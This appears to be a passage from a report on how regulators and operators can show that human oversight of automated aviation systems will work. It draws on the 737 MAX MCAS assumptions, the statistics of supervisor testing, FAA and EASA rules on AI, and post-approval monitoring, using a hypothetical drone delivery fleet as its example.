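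A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose 53 per cent between 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed this mainly to a new programme that encouraged controllers to report without fear of punishment. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general noted in 2013 that errors had also risen 39 per cent at en-route centres, where software had been detecting them automatically for years. Only the automatic counts showed that better reporting probably explained just part of the increase.

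Most of these problems become visible if the dashboard shows a little more for each indicator. For low-battery landings, the entry could be:

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate, count and flights | 4.0 per 10,000 (16 landings in 40,000 flights) |
| Usual range | 2 to 6 in most months |
| Worst site | Site C, 18 per 10,000 (9 in 5,000) |
| Completeness | All 8 sites, data to 30 November |
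| Staff reports about batteries | 36, down from 60 |
| Current action | Second pad at site C. Operations manager to check results in January |

An executive doesn't need all of this for 40 indicators at once. ICAO recommends letting people at different levels choose what to display and open the details behind a figure. Stephens and colleagues also expect executives and analysts to need different views. The executive's first screen could show only the indicators that have changed, lack data or need a decision. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a layout helps managers make better decisions.

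### Recording how people keep flights safe

All of the indicators so far count things going wrong or the work of preventing them. Prinzel and colleagues want safety management to "learn from all operations", including the ordinary flights that people keep safe. In the cockpit observations, for example, crews mismanaged 13 per cent of unexpected malfunctions, and the methods that worked in the other 87 per cent may be worth teaching to everyone.

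A dashboard should show the routine work that prevents incidents, especially when a manager wants to cut costs. Suppose supervisors at site D phone the vertiport before each lunchtime rush and delay a few departures if the pads are full. Site D has almost no low-battery landings, so its dashboard shows green, but it doesn't show the phone calls. A manager who sees a quiet site with spare staff time might give each supervisor more drones. The calls would stop, and low-battery landings would start to rise, with no record to explain why.

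Erik Hollnagel and others call this approach Safety-II, to distinguish it from the study of failures. Observers cost money, however, and people may behave differently when watched. A successful improvisation may be a shortcut that worked only by luck, and a company that praised it could spread a bad habit. There is no agreed way to count good adaptations, and little evidence that recording them reduces accidents.

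A company can start cheaply by asking supervisors a few questions after flights that nearly went wrong. When a supervisor diverts a drone in time, an analyst could ask what they noticed first, whether that information was on the screen, and what they would have done if they had been overseeing twice as many drones. If several supervisors say they rely on a phone call, the company can make sure they have time for it or add the pad's status to the display.

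## How can a regulator or operator show that human oversight will work?

A company that relies on a supervisor to notice a failing battery has to give the regulator reason to believe that the supervisor will notice it. Boeing had to make a similar argument about 737 MAX pilots, and two crashes showed that the argument was wrong.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this partly with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor's reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would move the tail again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

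The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing judged the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls
- this would take no exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column
- they would follow the procedure they had memorised, which included switching off the motor that moves the tail.

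FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and designed the supporting systems to meet the safety requirements for that rating.

Boeing also tested how pilots responded to the failure in an engineering simulator. It moved the simulated tail as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, because it wanted to see how pilots responded regardless of the cause. In real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

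Three crews faced this combination:

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then switched off the motor. The captain switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered most of more than 20 movements in six minutes, but the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
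| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Apparently switched off the motor after the second movement, but still had to pull hard to stay level. The motor was apparently on again shortly before the final dive | Crashed, killing 157 |

The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, so some details may have changed since. Its main finding is still convincing because none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed let MCAS act several times before switching off the motor.

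The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once for each high reading. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system helped the crew set priorities. Congress later exempted designs already under review, including two versions of the 737 MAX, but required other safety improvements to them.

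### When a safety case depends on a person

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument includes a person's response, a small change in the assumption about that person can make a large difference to the estimated risk.

Suppose a faulty sensor overstates the lunch drone's charge on one flight in 10,000. A company with 480,000 flights a year would have 48 such flights. Supervisors who catch 99 per cent of the faults would miss about one every two years, while supervisors who catch 80 per cent would miss almost ten a year. The company therefore needs to test the supervisor's response as carefully as it tests the sensor, under realistic working conditions.

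A sound test might go like this:

1. **Fix the pass mark.** Suppose the drone will be out of reach of any vertiport four minutes after its voltage starts to fall. The company could require a diversion within three minutes, and decide how many failures the safety case can tolerate. It should do this before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it will be tempting to explain the failures away.
2. **Recruit people like the future supervisors.** Under the draft US drone rule, these might have five hours' recent experience. The engineers who built the display would probably do better. After the 737 MAX accidents, HeraldNet's *Safety board* reported a similar suggestion, that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.
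3. **Give them the whole job.** If a supervisor will have eight drones, radio calls and other alerts to deal with, the test should include them all. It should also feed the false reading into the real software, so that every display shows what it would show in service. Boeing's simulation left this part out.
4. **Include long quiet periods.** A fault in the third uneventful hour is a harder test than one in the first ten minutes, when everyone is still alert.
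5. **Keep the failure a surprise.** Some sessions should have no fault at all, and others a different one, so that participants can't simply wait for a bad battery.
6. **Measure what people do.** The main results should be the time to the first correct action and the charge on landing. Ratings can add to these but not replace them, because people may not know what they missed.

Most testing of human oversight has to happen in a simulator. The FAA's guidance on testing cockpit equipment, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), calls flight the most realistic setting but the one with the least control over conditions. Some failures are also too dangerous to create in the air.

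The test is expensive because it needs both surprise and quiet periods. Once participants have seen one false battery reading, they will watch for another, so each person may provide only one useful trial in an afternoon. Companies will therefore want to stop after a few dozen trials.

### How much do 30 successes prove?

Suppose 30 supervisors each face the false reading once, and all 30 divert the drone in time. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 5 per cent:

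(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 10 per cent. At that rate, an operator with 48 faulty sensors a year would miss four or five of them. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Trials, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
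| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one of the 30 supervisors fails, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If six supervisors did five trials each, each person's habits would affect all five of their results. In the worst case, where each person always succeeds or always fails, the company has only six independent results and the limit is 39 per cent.

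Repeating the test until it succeeds also makes a poor design more likely to pass. A design with a true failure rate of 10 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, but a company that runs the full set of 30 trials three times has a 12 per cent chance of at least one perfect result. The regulator should therefore see every attempt.

A company is unlikely to run 2,995 surprise trials. It could more realistically claim that supervisors catch nine faults in ten and design the drone so that this is enough, for example by adding a second voltage sensor that triggers a diversion automatically. A larger sample can't make up for an unrealistic test. Boeing could have run thousands of trials without the stick shaker and learned little about how pilots would respond when it activated.

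### The rule on crew error

The main US rule on this subject for airliners is 14 CFR 25.1302. According to the Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the FAA adopted it in 2013 to reduce errors that come from poor design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make. The rule also removed differences from its European counterpart, CS 25.1302.

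The text in the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires a manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely perform every task for which the equipment is intended. The equipment has to meet this standard both alone and in combination with other equipment. There are four more specific requirements:

- The crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
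- These must be clear, and usable in the time available. If safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to see the effects of their actions.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the crew must be able to manage the kinds of error that can reasonably be expected in service.

The last requirement excludes malice, recklessness and lapses of manual flying skill. It would cover a pilot who misreads a display or selects the wrong mode. The FAA hasn't changed the rule's wording since 2013, even after the 737 MAX accidents.

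Manufacturers can show compliance in five ways: comparison with an approved design, description of the design, analysis, evaluations, and tests. The manufacturer runs evaluations itself and may use a prototype. Tests use equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present. For a new way of managing displays, the FAA doesn't accept analysis alone and expects trials of typical operations in a simulator or in flight. It also warns that two features that were acceptable on separate aircraft may not work together in one cockpit.

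The FAA leaves the choice of method to each project. It asks the manufacturer to propose who will take part and how much training they will need, and then agrees to the proposal. This flexibility is reasonable, since a new label needs less evidence than a new autopilot. It also means a company can comply with the rule and still have weak evidence about how people respond under pressure.

The rule applies only to equipment that crews use from their seats on an airliner's flight deck. It doesn't cover the lunch drone's supervisor, but its requirements would suit a ground station quite well. Under them, the supervisor would need to be able to see the voltage, understand what the drone will do next, stop a diversion, and recover after selecting the wrong drone.

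### Europe's requirements for AI

In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants a "clear and workable human role", with attention to training, responsibility, alerts, and the person's ability to override the system and recover. It also suggested questions that authorities could ask a company. For the lunch drone, the evidence might be:

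| EASA's question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| What should the system not be used for? | A list of conditions, such as gusts above a certain speed, in which the supervisor must not rely on the battery prediction |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and unusual conditions? | Trials with a false sensor reading, a storm and a failed radio link |
| Is the human role realistic? | Response times with eight drones, including after a quiet shift |
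| How will the company detect declining performance or misuse? | Regular comparison of predicted and actual charge on landing |

In slides from November 2025, EASA also moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives for AI to its human factors objectives. This seems right, because a company can measure how often people accept a wrong answer.

These ideas are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first proposal on AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

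AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general standards to individual domains of aviation. Setting domain requirements after the general standards makes sense, because a controller and a drone supervisor have different amounts of time to act. But until those requirements exist, a drone company won't know how much evidence about its supervisors EASA will expect.

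EASA (2026) has extended its guidance to advanced automation in a draft that was open for comment from June to August. With advanced automation, the person may be remote, or not present during the operation at all. If nobody is present, the company's safety case can't rely on someone stepping in at the last minute. The company has to show that people set safe limits beforehand and that the machine stays within them.

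### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from existing rules and adds to them only where they prove inadequate. It treats problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation doesn't have. The FAA wants to start with less critical uses and considers small drones ideal for gaining early experience.

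The FAA also rejects the language of teamwork. In its view, AI can't be a copilot or part of crew resource management, and describing it as if it were human makes it less clear who is responsible. The agency also worries that pilots would expect the software to fail the way a colleague does. EASA, by contrast, has a level for "human-AI teaming". The two agencies may still ask for much the same evidence, since both want people to understand the system's limits and be able to intervene.

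The FAA planned to publish position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026 but set no date for formal guidance. It handles each project through papers written for that project, so a manufacturer can get an answer about its own design before a general standard exists.

The FAA also uses AI in its own work. In October 2026, 23 Democratic members of a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office to review SMART, a new AI tool for managing air traffic (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). They feared that it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Their letter is not evidence that the tool has done either. A trial that measured controllers' decisions with and without the tool, including cases where the tool was wrong, would help to test these concerns.

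### Can existing methods cope with learning systems?

A good argument for the FAA's approach is that a supervisor needs clear information and time to act, whether engineers wrote the battery software by hand or trained it on past flights. MCAS was conventional software, and a more realistic version of an existing simulator test could have revealed the problem. Many AI systems also stop learning before they enter service. The FAA calls these "learned" AI, and a company can test a fixed version with people as it would any other software.

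EASA thinks existing methods won't be enough for systems that make decisions under human oversight. When it consulted on its 2024 guidance, it said such systems needed new human factors guidance and design principles. People may trust these systems too much or too little, and the systems may behave differently when conditions differ from those in the training data.

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of machine-learning software "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Engineers can normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but they can't do this for thousands of learned values in a neural network. They may also be unable to list all the ways the network could fail.

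This makes it hard to rely on the old methods for the human side, because testing the supervisor requires a list of failures to present. One option is to make the software produce wrong outputs without simulating the cause, but Boeing did something similar and missed the other alerts that the underlying fault would trigger. Feeding bad data into the real software would be better because it would reproduce those side effects too, though it would still miss failures that nobody thought to provoke.

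Remote supervision is also harder to assess with the existing methods, which suit a crew with one aircraft and one cockpit. For a drone fleet, the test has to cover the whole control room, including handovers and events that affect every drone at once.

NASA's research agenda suggests that some of the necessary knowledge is missing. Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, identify five needs:

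- how well people and machines perform together as a whole
- what happens when they divide the work in new ways
- whether people in these teams can still deal with dangers that nobody foresaw
- how to show that AI components work correctly and do no unintended harm
- what makes communication between person and machine clear, timely and accurate.

The third is probably the hardest to test, because an experimenter can only present failures that somebody has already imagined.

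Existing methods therefore seem good enough to test how a supervisor responds to a known failure of a fixed system, if companies apply them thoroughly. Finding the failures worth testing and judging systems that keep changing require new methods. Until those methods exist, a company should not claim that its supervisors will catch every software error.

### Monitoring after approval

A company can keep collecting evidence after its drones enter service. For AI that no longer learns, the FAA includes this in the normal programme for monitoring an aircraft's safety after approval. The data can show whether the software is performing as expected and how urgently any fault needs correcting. EASA's questions also cover misuse and changes in the data.

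The company should also monitor its supervisors' responses. If all 48 false readings in the first year lead to a diversion in time, the company will have 78 successes, including the 30 simulator trials. That would lower the highest plausible failure rate from 9.5 to 3.8 per cent, provided the two sets of cases are comparable.

The company has to look for failures to count them, because a drone with a false reading may land safely with the help of a tailwind, and nobody will report it. Comparing every drone's measured voltage with the charge shown on the supervisor's screen would reveal such cases. The company should use the results to improve the system rather than to punish supervisors.

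The company should also decide in advance what would make it act. Two missed faults in three months might be a reasonable trigger for reviewing how many drones each supervisor oversees. If supervisors miss 5 per cent of faults and the company has 12 faults every three months, two or more misses would occur by chance in about one in eight of those periods, so the company should look more closely before making any larger change.

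Software updates make older evidence less useful. The FAA requires a new safety check for each new version of a learned system, however often the company updates it. If an update makes battery alerts appear 30 seconds later, last year's response times no longer show that supervisors have enough time, and the company should repeat at least part of the human test. Software that keeps learning in service may have no fixed version to test. The FAA says such systems might need repeated certification, and it has made methods for approving them a lower priority until there is more research.
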